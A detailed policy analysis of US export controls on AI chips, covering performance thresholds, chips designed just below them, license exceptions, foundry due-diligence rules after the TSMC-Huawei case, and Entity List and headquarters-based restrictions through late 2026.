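A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip typically has to read the model's parameters, the numbers that training produced, and do about two operations with each. If a model uses 70 billion parameters for every token, stored at one byte each, the chip has to read 70 gigabytes per token. The H100 can read 3.35 terabytes per second, so the reading takes about 21 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes less than a tenth of a millisecond. Nvidia's H20 can read about 4 terabytes per second, so it needs 17.5 milliseconds for the reading and half a millisecond for the arithmetic. It can therefore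 produce at most about 57 tokens per second for a single user, compared with 48 on the H100, although its TPP is only 15 percent as high. Patel and colleagues reported a similar difference, with one of the new Chinese-market chips more than 20 percent ahead of the H100 at inference.

That advantage shrinks when an operator serves many people at once. The chip can read each parameter once and use it for all of them, so arithmetic takes up more of the time. In this simplified example, the H20 becomes limited by computing power at about 37 simultaneous users, and the H100 overtakes it at about 44. Real systems also read stored context for each user, which favors the H20 again when conversations are long. Computing power matters most for training and for processing the user's prompt, whose tokens the chip can work on together. It takes almost seven H20s to match the TPP of one H100.

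Chips other than the H20 could also comply with the limits and still run language models well. In *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, Ning and Wentzlaff (2025) searched through compliant chip designs and estimated how well they would run these models. They estimated that their best designs would outperform a restricted chip by 27 percent at generating tokens and by 4 percent at processing prompts. Nobody has built these chips, but the estimates suggest that designing a chip around the limits could give better performance than switching off parts of an existing one.

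Computing power has grown faster than memory bandwidth. Between Nvidia's A100 and its B200, 16-bit computing power rose about sevenfold and memory bandwidth about fourfold, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). As this gap widens, memory bandwidth limits more of the work, and total processing performance (TPP) becomes a poorer guide to how well a chip runs models.

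### Does every limit become a target?

The A800, H20 and RTX 4090D suggest a general argument against numerical limits:

1. A published limit tells designers exactly how powerful a chip may be.
2. A company will design a chip just below the limit if the sales it saves are worth more than the redesign costs.
3. The limit measures only part of what makes a chip useful, so the designer can cut that part and keep or improve the rest.
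4. BIS then has to change the limit or the measure, and once it publishes the new one, designers start again.

Designers plainly know the limits, and for Nvidia the redesigns have been worth the cost. China supplied about 26 percent of Nvidia's revenue before the chip controls, according to IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), a report from an American think tank that opposes such sales. The first reports of the H20 came three weeks after the October 2023 rule. That is too little time to design a new processor, but a company can disable parts of one it already makes, which in Kane's terms keeps the cost of avoidance low.

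It is harder to say how useful the reduced chips remain. Good software could recover most of what the A800 and H800 lost. The H20 lost most of its value for training but none of its speed at generating text for a single user. The argument against the October 2022 test is therefore strong, while the argument against the 2023 test depends on what BIS most wants to prevent. The bureau's stated reason for the new limits was the training of advanced models with military uses, and the H20 is far behind at training.

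BIS can also act without changing the limit. In 2025 the government restricted sales of the H20, which was still below the published limits, and later allowed them again.

Defenders of numerical limits reply that redesigned chips are still worse. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculated that Nvidia's B300, its most powerful data-center chip of 2025, offers 5.16 times as much TPP per dollar as the H20. A Chinese company training on H20s would also need more servers, networking and electricity for the same work, so it would train fewer or smaller models on the same budget.

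This reply only works while the weaker chip is also worse value. IFP made this point about the B30A, which Nvidia was reportedly planning for China with half the performance of the B300 at about half the price. Buyers could link twice as many B30As to match the B300's performance, and IFP estimated that a training cluster built this way would cost only about 20 percent more than an equivalent one built from B300s. The B30A was far above the limits and would have needed a license, but the example shows that halving a chip's performance may matter very little to someone buying thousands of chips, unless supply is short.

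The other defense of a precise limit is Kaplow's general argument that companies can comply more easily if they know the limit in advance. The commenters who asked BIS for a formula wanted that certainty. A vague standard would not stop companies from designing chips for the Chinese market either, because they would aim for whatever BIS had last approved.

A better measure might reduce the problem while keeping the certainty. Ning and Wentzlaff found that chips with similar theoretical computing power vary widely in how well they run models. Adding limits on features of the chip's architecture narrowed the spread in predicted performance by a factor of up to 42.4. They also proposed defining gaming chips by designs that are inherently poor at AI, so that how a company markets a chip would no longer matter. BIS took a small step in this direction in January 2026, when it used memory bandwidth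 as well as TPP to decide which chips for China qualify for case-by-case review. But each added feature gives exporters more to calculate, and designers can still improve any feature BIS leaves out.

### Fixed limits and faster chips

The limits would have a different effect each year even if no one designed around them, because the best chips keep improving. Del Sozzo and colleagues at MIT studied Nvidia's data-center chips from the mid-2000s through 2025. Dense computing power at 16 bits doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth took more than three years to double. At that rate of growth in computing power, the best chip gains about 60 percent a year on a fixed limit. If BIS had raised its 4,800 limit at the same pace since October 2022, the limit would now be about 35,000.

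The researchers also compared the TPP of Nvidia's most powerful chip of 2025 with that of the most powerful chip it could export under each version of the rules. Under the October 2022 limits, the ratio would have been 3.54. Under the tighter limits, with the H20 as the best exportable chip, it was 23.6, which held buyers to performance that Nvidia had passed in 2020. The ratio fell back to 3.54 in December 2025, when the United States agreed to allow sales of the H200, a close relative of the H100 with more memory.

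The match arises because the H800 and the H200 both have the TPP of an H100. The first rule restricted the links between chips but not the chips' computing power, so the H200 decision returned the policy to its starting point in terms of TPP.

These ratios hold only if the controls work and no foreign company sells a comparable chip. They also cover only what BIS measures. The B300 has 23.6 times the TPP of the H20 but only about twice the memory bandwidth, at about 8 terabytes per second, and memory bandwidth often determines how fast a chip generates text.

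Like the computer limits of the 1990s, a fixed performance limit also covers more products each year, which gives sellers more reason to design around it or lobby for its removal. BIS expected some of this. It wrote in 2023 that it would review its technical parameters over time, and it exempted gaming chips so that the entry would not gradually cover more of them. But the exemption had a fixed ceiling of 4,800, which the RTX 4090 already exceeded.

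Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* discusses a sliding scale based on performance as an alternative to a fixed limit. BIS could, for example, allow sales of chips with up to a set fraction of the best American chip's performance. The limit would then rise as American chips improved, without a new rule, though companies would still design chips to fall below it.

The choice between a fixed limit and one that rises automatically depends on what the controls are for. A fixed limit suits controls meant to prevent particular calculations, such as those for designing a nuclear weapon. The computing power these calculations need doesn't change as chips improve, so a rising limit would eventually let China buy enough of it. A rising limit suits the older American policy of staying a couple of generations ahead. In 2022 the United States replaced that policy with the goal of as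 large a lead as possible, which a fixed limit serves because the gap widens as American chips improve.

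## Exemptions written into the rules

If BIS raised its performance limit to allow exports of gaming cards, it would also allow exports of every data-center chip with the same performance. BIS can instead keep the limit and add an exemption for gaming cards.

### Who has to prove what

An exclusion removes the license requirement, while a license exception waives the need for an individual license if the export meets certain conditions. BIS officials told GAO they had used similar exceptions for agricultural goods sent to Cuba and for encryption products. BIS can also approve a buyer in advance as a validated end-user (VEU), so suppliers can ship to it without applying for a license each time. A transition period lets companies finish business they began under the old rule.

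| Form | Who has to show what | What BIS learns |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | The exporter classifies its own goods, and BIS has to find and challenge a mistake. | Usually nothing |
| License exception | The exporter has to meet the conditions and keep the evidence. | Anything from a code on an export filing to a detailed advance notice |
| Pre-approved buyer | The buyer has to satisfy BIS before the first shipment. | The buyer's customers, security and compliance procedures |
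| Transition period | The exporter has to show that the business began before the cut-off date. | Little, unless the company must apply for a license to continue |

BIS can attach conditions to an exemption. For example, the November 2026 exclusion for American-owned buyers requires exporters to file reports, which give BIS more information than it gets from some license exceptions.

Transition periods can be short. Under the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, goods that lost an exemption could still travel on the old terms if they were aboard a carrier on May 15 and arrived by June 14, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). The November 2026 rule has a similar 30-day clause for goods in transit. It also gives data centers that already provide significant computing power to Chinese companies 90 days to obtain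 a license to continue. BIS may take 90 days to decide an application, so an operator that spends two weeks preparing one could reach the deadline without an answer.

### Notified Advanced Computing

Companies told BIS that the October 2022 rule controlled more technology than national security required, and some asked BIS to be "surgical". GAO lists the new license exceptions among BIS's responses to such complaints. The first, Notified Advanced Computing (NAC), came in the October 2023 rule, and BIS said it was meant to reduce disruption to supply chains. NAC also eased a problem that the same rule created by controlling powerful gaming cards for the first time.

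An exporter that wants to use NAC for a sale to China first checks whether the item qualifies. BIS's *§ 740.8 Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)* allows the exception for all items in entries 3A090 and 4A090 and the matching "z" paragraphs, apart from those that both meet the higher limits of 3A090.a and are "designed or marketed for use in a datacenter". The exporter then files a notice on BIS's website with the item's total processing performance (TPP), its performance density and documents showing how the maker designed and marketed it. BIS replies within 25 days that the exporter may ship or needs a license.

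BIS received 66 of these notices between October 2023 and late 2024. That is few compared with the 1,700 extra license applications a year that BIS had predicted from the first rule, so NAC can't have saved officials much work. GAO calls the notices applications, which is accurate because BIS can refuse them. NAC's main benefit to exporters is a short deadline, but even that may not be enough for a company planning a product. Nvidia still made the RTX 4090D, which needs no notice, although the stronger RTX 4090 was eligible for NAC.

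In January 2025 BIS added questions to the notice as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which it never enforced. Exporters would have had to list the buyer's other approvals over the past twelve months and give the chip's memory bandwidth. They would also have had to say whether the chips were going into a computing cluster, how powerful the cluster would be, and whether outside companies would use it.

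### Advanced Computing Authorized

NAC originally also covered countries that raise national security or missile concerns but are not under an arms embargo, and exporters did not have to notify BIS of those sales. This was confusing because the exception had "notified" in its name. In April 2024 BIS moved those sales into a separate exception, Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA). ACA covers the same items as NAC and also allows transfers within a country, but a company headquartered in China or another D:5 country cannot receive goods under it in any country.

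The exporter decides for itself whether it qualifies and marks the shipment as ACA. A notice to exporters, *Update to License Code C68 (NAC) (NO notification required)*, covered the filing code for such shipments. BIS can therefore count them afterwards, but it cannot stop one beforehand. Officials told GAO that misuse could lead to enforcement. When BIS planned a worldwide license requirement in January 2025, it widened ACA to match, so that a gaming card sent to a shop in Portugal, for example, would not need a license.

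### Gaming chips

A gaming chip comes under entry 3A090 only if its total processing performance (TPP) is 4,800 or more, so a small increase in computing power can take a card sold to a buyer in China from no paperwork to a 25-day wait.

The exclusion for weaker cards addresses the warning that Drexel of CNAS gave about video-game chips. BIS also doesn't have to review sales in a very large consumer market, but it therefore gets no information about who buys the cards or how many they buy.

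### Approved data centers

In October 2023 BIS extended the license requirement to more countries. A data center in one of them might buy chips in many batches, and each batch could need its own license. BIS already let exporters ship certain goods without individual licenses to foreign companies it had certified. Its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), in force from October 2, 2024, adapted that program to data centers. According to *Export License Exception Expanded*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, BIS presented the rule both as relief for exporters and as a way to ensure high standards of physical security and cybersecurity.

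The operator applies rather than the exporter. BIS may ask it for detailed information about its customers, security and compliance procedures, as the trade publication Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported. The host country's government must also assure the United States that the technology will be safe there. Under its guidelines, BIS asks for a track record or a credible plan on security, export compliance and human rights. The operator, its parent and its subsidiaries must have no ties to military end users. Approval covers specific data centers, and under BIS's *§ 748.15 Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)*, an operator may move chips within a country only to another of its own approved sites.

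This exemption gives the government more than an ordinary license would, because BIS learns how the whole data center operates and the operator accepts continuing duties in exchange for faster deliveries. A small operator may find these requirements too burdensome, since it has to meet them all before it knows whether BIS will approve.

In January 2025 BIS split the VEU program in two. A "universal" VEU, from the United States or a listed ally, could build data centers in most of the world under one authorization if it notified BIS 180 days before chips went to a new site. It could place no more than 25 percent of its AI computing power outside the listed countries, and no more than 7 percent in any single unlisted country. A company owning the equivalent of a million H100s could have put the equivalent of up to 70,000 in Malaysia. American companies also had to keep at least half of their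 AI computing power in the United States. A "national" VEU, from an unlisted country, could receive chips only in a specified country and up to a fixed amount.

### Small orders, allies and manufacturers

The AI Diffusion Rule would have required a license to send the most powerful chips anywhere in the world. BIS wrote three exceptions into the same document, so it was anticipating objections rather than responding to public comments on the rule. Hogan Lovells says the exceptions were meant to ease disruption for allies and other business partners.

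License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP) was for small buyers. Each could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s. This limit covered a buyer's orders from all suppliers combined, so splitting an order among several exporters would not have raised it. Buyers could not use the exception if they, their headquarters or their parent company were in a D:5 country or Macau. The buyer had to sign a certificate, which the exporter would send to BIS within 30 days of shipping. BIS would get advance notice only of shipments of 3.2 million TPP or more, roughly 200 H100s.

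License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA) was for buyers in 18 places, including the United States, Japan, Germany and Taiwan, whose parent companies were also based in one of those places. Buyers had to promise not to pass the chips to companies from outside the 18 places without permission, or to rent them to such companies for training the most powerful closed models. BIS would see the promise in advance only for orders above 253 million TPP, about 16,000 H100s.

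License Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing (ACM) covers chips that have not yet reached a user. An AI chip may cross several borders between the factory, the packaging plant, the server maker and the warehouse, and each crossing could need a license under a worldwide requirement. ACM lets private companies outside D:5 countries receive chips for development, production or storage, as long as neither the company's parent nor the final customer is based in a D:5 country or Macau. The exporter must record how many chips enter and leave each facility and update the records at least every six months.

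### After November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed the worldwide license requirement in November 2026, so buyers in countries such as Germany no longer need the AIA exception. In the investment newsletter *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, Gayed (2026) lists AIA and LPP among the deletions. Losing LPP matters more in Brazil, one of the five countries BIS added to the license requirement. Under the unenforced rule, a Brazilian university could have bought a few hundred H100s on a certificate, but now its supplier needs a license.

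Morrison Foerster reported that the ACM exemption remained in place. It is still needed because a chip passing through a server plant in Malaysia would otherwise require a license under the new rule.

It is less clear whether the data-center program survived. Gayed says in one place that the deletion removed the program's caps and in another that it removed the whole framework. The program is older than the AI Diffusion Rule, so BIS could have dropped the 2025 additions and kept the original. If the whole framework is gone, operators in the five added countries lost a way to avoid repeated applications just as BIS began requiring those applications.

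NAC and ACA also predate the AI Diffusion Rule, and neither is on Gayed's list. In May 2026 guidance, BIS (2026) still told exporters to seek a license for Chinese-owned companies unless a listed exception was available. BIS had named NAC and ACA among those exceptions in an April 2024 amendment. Both have probably survived, as has the gaming exclusion, which is part of entry 3A090 itself.

### Are exemptions a good idea?

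The general argument for exemptions is that BIS cannot foresee every use of a chip, so it has to write broad rules that also restrict harmless trade. Reviewing that trade one license at a time is slow, so BIS should exempt whole classes of it.

There is good evidence that the rules caught harmless trade. BIS had to explain that the 2022 rule was not meant for telecommunications equipment such as internet routers, and some companies told GAO that they had stopped exporting until they understood what the rules allowed. But whether goods are harmless depends on how buyers use them, and BIS controls chips by their performance because it has trouble seeing what Chinese buyers do with them. When it exempts a chip because the maker sells it to gamers, it is again guessing how buyers will use it.

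Licensing is slow partly because the government has chosen to run it that way. Under NAC, BIS commits to an answer in 25 days, and it could set the same deadline for simple license applications without exempting anything. Without enough staff, though, officials would meet the deadline by refusing applications or by approving them without proper review. Exemptions let officials spend their time on harder cases.

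The objection to exempting whole classes is that BIS has to define each one, and companies can try to work around every definition. LPP's limit applied to each buyer, so someone who controlled several companies would have had reason to split orders among them. *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, an analysis by the law firm Jenner & Block, listed removing low-volume exceptions as one option for a replacement rule. ACM allows companies to develop chips but not to train AI models. Because a company developing a training chip has to test it by training a model, officials would have to decide when that testing counts as prohibited training.

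Even without exemptions, the rules would still draw such lines, because the performance limit is one. A condition works better when BIS can check it and a company can't meet it without changing something important. ACM works fairly well because inspectors can compare its records with the chips in a warehouse. A condition about marketing works badly because a company can meet it by changing an advertisement.

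### Five thousand gaming cards

Suppose an AI company in Shanghai orders 5,000 RTX 4090D cards to run language models. Their combined TPP is 23.5 million, equal to that of nearly 1,500 H100s. Each card still falls outside entry 3A090 because it is classified as a gaming chip, regardless of the size of the order or the buyer's plans. The exporter therefore needs no license under that entry and sends no notice. The exporter would still need a license if it knew the cards were for a supercomputer as the regulations define one, or if the buyer were on the Entity List and the listing covered such cards.

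If the company orders the stronger RTX 4090 instead, the exporter has to use NAC or apply for a license. The questions BIS drafted in January 2025 would have revealed that the cards were going into a cluster and how powerful it would be. BIS would have asked these questions about an order for the RTX 4090, but not about an order for 5,000 of the slightly weaker card.

A reseller might fit the RTX 4090D into servers and advertise them to data centers. The phrase "designed or marketed" doesn't specify whose marketing counts. If the reseller's marketing counts, the card would fall under 3A090.a and NAC would no longer be available, even though an identical card sold in a shop would remain outside the entry.

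The exclusion also limits later rules. The November 2026 control on rented computing applies to chips classified in 3A090 and to the machines that contain them. It would not apply if a data center in Malaysia rented RTX 4090Ds to the Shanghai company, even with the roughly 2,550 cards needed to pass the rule's threshold of 12 million TPP.

Slow connections between the cards make them a poor choice for training a large model, which was BIS's main concern in 2023, but matter much less when each card runs its own copy of a smaller model. BIS could require a notice for bulk orders, which would show where the cards were going without affecting ordinary gamers. Buyers would then spread their orders among shops, and BIS would have to decide whether retailers should keep track of their customers.

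## Chip factories and the presumption that a chip is controlled

A contract chip factory, known as a foundry, often cannot look up a chip's performance the way an exporter of finished chips can. It makes chips that other companies have designed and may ship them before anyone has assembled the final product, so it has to rely on what the customer says about what the chip can do and who will use it.

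### What a foundry can see

A foundry produces dies, the small rectangles of silicon that carry the circuits. A packaging company then assembles one or more dies, sometimes with memory, into a finished chip. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), a foundry may learn little about the chip it is helping to make. The foundry's contract may forbid it to analyze the customer's design file, and performance is hard to judge from the file anyway. If another company does the packaging, the customer can order a die that looks harmless and have it built into a chip that exceeds the limits in entry 3A090.

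BIS had tried to help foundries in October 2023 with a "red flag", a warning sign that obliges a company to investigate before it ships. It applied to products with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors, the tiny switches that make up a circuit. By January 2025, BIS had concluded that chips with fewer transistors, which the red flag did not cover, could also exceed the limits.

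### The dies that reached Huawei

In the autumn of 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian research firm, took apart an Ascend 910B, an AI processor from the Chinese company Huawei. It found a die made by TSMC of Taiwan, the world's largest foundry. Huawei is on the Entity List, and TSMC said it had not supplied Huawei since September 2020.

According to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025), the die matched one that TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei. TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo, and in November 2024 the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop sending China any chips that could be used for AI and were made on 7-nanometer or more advanced processes. BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025.

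Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, told Reuters that TSMC had made nearly three million chips to the matching design and that they had probably ended up with Huawei. Reuters's sources said TSMC could face a fine of $1 billion or more. The regulations allow fines of up to twice the value of the transactions, so a fine that large would imply at least $500 million of business. As of April 2025 the government had taken no public action against TSMC, which said it was cooperating.

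Heim thought TSMC should have refused the order, because the design was for AI and the customer was headquartered in China. If he is right, the existing rules were good enough in this case and TSMC failed to apply them. BIS concluded more broadly that a foundry should no longer rely only on what its customer says about a chip, because of what it called persistent attempts to get around the controls through intermediaries and shell companies.

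### Memory as an input

Besides dies, Huawei needed high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to supply its AI processors with a model's parameters fast enough. Only a few companies make HBM in volume, chiefly SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

Until December 2024, the entries for AI chips covered finished processors and computers but not HBM sold separately. A Chinese company that obtained dies from TSMC or a Chinese factory could buy HBM abroad and assemble the processor at home. BIS ended this by adding HBM to the control list as 3A090.c. Squire Patton Boggs said the December rules were meant to delay China's development of advanced AI and its efforts to build its own chip industry.

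TechInsights later found TSMC dies and an older generation of HBM in Huawei's next processor, the Ascend 910C, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). Huawei could have bought that memory before the control began, so the finding is better evidence of Huawei's dependence on foreign parts than of any failure in the new control.

### The presumption of January 2025

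BIS published its foundry due diligence rule on January 16, 2025, and companies had to comply from January 31. The rule applies to logic chips, meaning chips that process data rather than store it, if the foundry makes them on a 16/14-nanometer or more advanced process or with non-planar transistors. When a foundry or packaging company wants to ship such a chip, BIS presumes that it falls under 3A090.a and that its maker designed or marketed it for data centers. The shipper can overcome the presumption in any of these ways:

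- The chip's designer is "approved" or "authorized".
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the D:5 countries, and attests that the transistor count is below a set limit.
- A packaging company on BIS's approved list packages the chip and makes the same attestation.

The limit is 30 billion transistors for the whole package. For chips without HBM, it rises to 35 billion for shipments in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029. BIS's explanation of the rule gives no higher figure for 2028, so on a literal reading the limit drops back to 30 billion that year.

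The foundry estimates a chip's transistor count by multiplying the area of each die by the number of transistors its process can fit into a square millimeter, then adding up the dies in the package. On a process that fits 100 million per square millimeter, a single die reaches 30 billion at 300 square millimeters. Two dies of 200 square millimeters in one package come to 40 billion, so dividing a large chip into several dies in the same package doesn't lower the count.

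An approved designer is one that BIS and other agencies have vetted and put on a public list. BIS itself chose the 33 companies on the first list, including Nvidia, Apple and Tesla. Others have to apply. The agencies look at an applicant's ownership, its compliance record, its history of buying advanced chips and its ability to prevent diversion, and they can later revoke approval. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country are not eligible, because BIS thinks they could come under heavy pressure to give foundries false information.

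Authorized status was meant to cover designers temporarily while BIS had not yet vetted them. A designer qualified if it was headquartered in Taiwan or a country in Group A:1 or A:5, which are mostly US partners, and had no location or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. It also had to give its foundry certain information, including which chips it bought and how many, for the foundry to pass on to BIS every quarter. The foundry also fills in a vetting form, with questions such as whether the final destination is a freight forwarder or whether anyone seems to be paying too much. Until April 13, 2026, a designer could use this status without applying for approval. After that date, it would have to apply, and the status would last only 180 days from the application.

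### How this differs from a performance limit

BIS changed the evidence a foundry needs to show that a chip is within the limits on total processing performance (TPP) and performance density, but left the limits themselves unchanged. A foundry could previously ship a chip based on the customer's description unless something looked wrong. Under the presumption, it must treat the chip as a restricted data-center chip unless a source BIS trusts confirms otherwise. A data sheet from a designer that is neither approved nor authorized is not enough, even if it is accurate.

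TSMC therefore could no longer have relied on Sophgo's description of its chip. Sophgo, as a Chinese company, could not have been approved or authorized, so TSMC or an approved packager would have had to vouch for the transistor count.

The presumption also burdens harmless chips, because a phone processor or network chip made on an advanced process is initially presumed to be controlled, just as an AI chip is. BIS expected most of these chips to overcome the presumption easily, because designers in the countries eligible for authorized status provide the vast majority of advanced foundries' revenue. It predicted 375 extra license applications a year, far fewer than from the October 2022 controls.

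Transistor count is also only a rough guide to performance. BIS chose it because a foundry and a packager can check it between them, and it considered a chip below the limit "very unlikely" to be an advanced AI chip. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors. But a chip a quarter of its size, built the same way, would have 20 billion transistors, a TPP of nearly 4,000 and the same performance density of 19.4, which would put it well inside 3A090.a. BIS's method assumes that the designer has packed the die as tightly as the process allows, so it would give a count above 20 billion, but that count could still be under the 30 billion limit. A packager could therefore honestly attest to the chip's transistor count without finding out that the chip is controlled.

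### Corrections, comments and a later deadline

The Bureau of Industry and Security had to correct the rule's version of entry 3A090 within a month. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the chip industry's trade group, commented on March 14, 2025, the last day allowed. Its *SIA Public Comment on January 16 IFR* (2025) has a separate part for questions and comments on the foundry provisions.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) next moved the deadline for authorized designers from April 13 to December 31, 2026, in *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026). The extension took effect on April 7, six days before designers that had not applied would have lost their status. BIS said that applicants needed more time and that it needed more time to process their applications. It expected the extension to bring 75 more requests and 20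 more approved designers.

A chip designer that applies on the last day of 2026 will keep its authorized status for 180 days, until late June 2027. If BIS has not approved the designer by then, its foundry will have to rely on the transistor count or get a license. BIS has already needed one extension, partly because of its own workload.

### The narrowing of November 2026

In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security cut the number of ways to overcome the presumption for designers in places that face a license requirement for AI chips. It said this would give the government oversight of companies from certain countries that seek to use advanced chip production elsewhere. A Korean trade newspaper, the Electronic Times, gave the details in an article by 이 (2026), *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*. A foundry or packager can no longer use a transistor count to clear a chip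 if the designer is located in, or has its ultimate parent in, any of the following:

- a D:5 country, such as China
- a country in groups D:1 or D:4, which raise national security or missile technology concerns
- Malaysia or another of the five countries that the same rule added to the license requirement.

| Designer | How a foundry could clear its chip before November 19, 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
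| Approved | The designer's status | No change |
| Authorized, for example in Japan | The designer's status or a transistor count | No change, but authorized status is due to run out |
| Neither, in Malaysia | A transistor count | Only if BIS approves the designer |
| Headquartered in China | A transistor count | Apparently no way |

The Electronic Times article attributes the change to a scheme in which Chinese investors would set up a front company in Southeast Asia, divide an AI design into chips below the transistor limit, and order them from a Korean or Taiwanese foundry. Judging by the H100 arithmetic, this could work, since a quarter-sized chip remains powerful and a buyer can connect several. BIS also had some reason to suspect companies outside China. When it issued the foundry rule in January 2025, it added 16 companies to the Entity List in a related action, two of them listed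 under Singapore.

But the narrowing affects much more than the scheme. Because Chinese designers are not eligible for approval, foundries seem to have no way left to clear those designers' chips, including phone processors that nobody would use to train a model. BIS could have kept the attestation and lowered the transistor limit for these countries, so that the smallest chips could still be cleared. 이 writes that small designers without approved status were the main users of the transistor count, and warns of harm to Samsung's foundry business and to Korean packagers. Six of the 24 packaging companies on BIS's original list are Korean. Morrison Foerster notes that companies had generally expected only some parts of the November rule, and that the unexpected parts will have major effects across many industries.

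### A camera chip from Penang

A hypothetical Malaysian-owned company with thirty engineers in Penang designs a chip that helps security cameras recognize license plates. The chip does 10 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 80, one-twentieth of the lowest TPP threshold in entry 3A090. A foundry in Taiwan makes the chip on a 12-nanometer process, with a die area of 100 square millimeters. If the process fits 30 million transistors per square millimeter, the chip has 3 billion transistors.

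In October 2026 this chip was presumed to be controlled because of the process used to make it, but the presumption was easy to overcome. An approved packager in Taiwan attested that each chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors and shipped the chips to Penang, Malaysia. Even without the attestation, the company would have run little risk, because BIS was not enforcing the worldwide license requirement, and the requirement it did enforce did not cover Malaysia.

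Since November 19, the packager's attestation no longer counts and Malaysia is on the list of destinations that require a license, so the packager has to treat a camera chip as a data-center processor. Authorized status doesn't help, because Malaysia is in neither of the eligible country groups. The manufacturing exception, ACM, probably doesn't help either, because since the January 2025 rule it covers 3A090.a chips only if they come from approved or authorized designers.

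The company can ask BIS to approve it. It meets the basic conditions because it has designed chips and has no Chinese parent, but BIS described the application as being for designers who plan to make 3A090.a chips, and this company does not. It would also have to show a compliance record, which it may never have needed before. Alternatively, the packager can apply for a license. Advanced chips take about three months to make, so a batch ordered in September could be finished in December, too late for the 30-day clause on goods in transit and without permission to be shipped to Penang.

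The company may have a simpler way to keep selling. If its customer is a German camera maker, the packager can send the finished chips straight from Taiwan to Germany, which is not on the list of destinations that need a license. The company would still need a license to have samples sent to its own engineers' office in Penang.

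## Rules that follow a company's headquarters and owners

The camera company in Penang can at least ask BIS for approval, because it has no Chinese parent. BIS can identify a buyer it wants to restrict, wherever the buyer is located, by naming it on the Entity List, by looking at who owns it, or by looking at where its ultimate parent has its headquarters.

### Names on the Entity List

The Commerce Department created the Entity List in February 1997 to deal with nuclear proliferation, but the grounds for listing a company are now much broader. Under the listing process described in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), officials need reasonable cause to believe, from specific facts, that a foreign company has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests or poses a significant risk of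 doing so. A committee of the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and sometimes Treasury can add a company by majority vote, but removal must be unanimous, so a single department can keep a company on the list.

Each entry specifies which goods need a license and how officials review applications. Some entries require a license for every item under US jurisdiction, including goods far less advanced than an AI chip.

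BIS traditionally applied an entry only to the listed company and to parts of it in the same country that were not "legally distinct", such as a branch. A subsidiary is legally distinct, so exporters could sell to it unless BIS had listed it too or the exporter had information that the goods were for the listed parent. With three exceptions, an entry also did not cover the listed company's own sales offices in other countries.

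A listed company could therefore set up a new company and buy through it. BIS wrote that it often had to publish rules adding such affiliates to the list, and that their owners could then create more.

### Three buyers and three tests

The table shows how each test would treat three hypothetical buyers.

| Buyer | Is it on the Entity List? | Do listed companies own at least 50 percent? | Is its headquarters or ultimate parent in China? |
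|---|---|---|---|
| New Malaysian company, wholly owned by a listed Chinese company | Not until BIS adds it | Yes, from its first day | Yes |
| Malaysian company, 49 percent owned by a listed Chinese company and 51 percent by local investors | No | No | Probably not |
| Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese AI company that BIS has not listed | No | No | Yes |

The headquarters test covers two of the three buyers, but it applies only to advanced AI chips and the machines that contain them. It also depends on the location of a company's headquarters, which the company can change. If the Chinese founders of an AI company moved its headquarters to Singapore and held the shares personally, the company might have no Chinese parent.

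The ownership test applies only if BIS has listed the owner. It can cover many more kinds of goods than the headquarters test, but BIS has suspended it.

### The headquarters test and the AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security introduced the headquarters test in its October 2023 rule, which took effect on November 17. Under the test, exporters needed a license if they knew that restricted chips were for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. Without it, a Chinese cloud company could have bought the chips through a subsidiary in a country that the license requirement did not cover.

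The law firm Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* explains how this requirement later came into doubt. In January 2025, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS moved the headquarters test for the more powerful chips, those in 3A090.a, into the section of the regulations containing the new worldwide requirement, but left the test for the weaker chips in 3A090.b where it was.

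After BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, exporters had to work out whether the announcement also covered the older requirement that BIS had moved. If it did, they needed a license to sell a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia the weaker chips but not the more powerful ones. BIS almost certainly did not intend that result, but it did not address the question directly for a year.

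### The guidance of May 31, 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) responds to questions about whether the bureau still enforced the 2023 requirement for the more powerful chips, and confirms that it did. The bureau's policy of non-enforcement applied to license requirements based on the destination country, and only if the buyer had no headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau.

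BIS also wrote that, "until further notice", the guidance did not require "bona fide" data center operators to stop using, storing or servicing such chips. It offered no similar relief to the companies that had sold them, and referred readers to the procedure for reporting their own violations.

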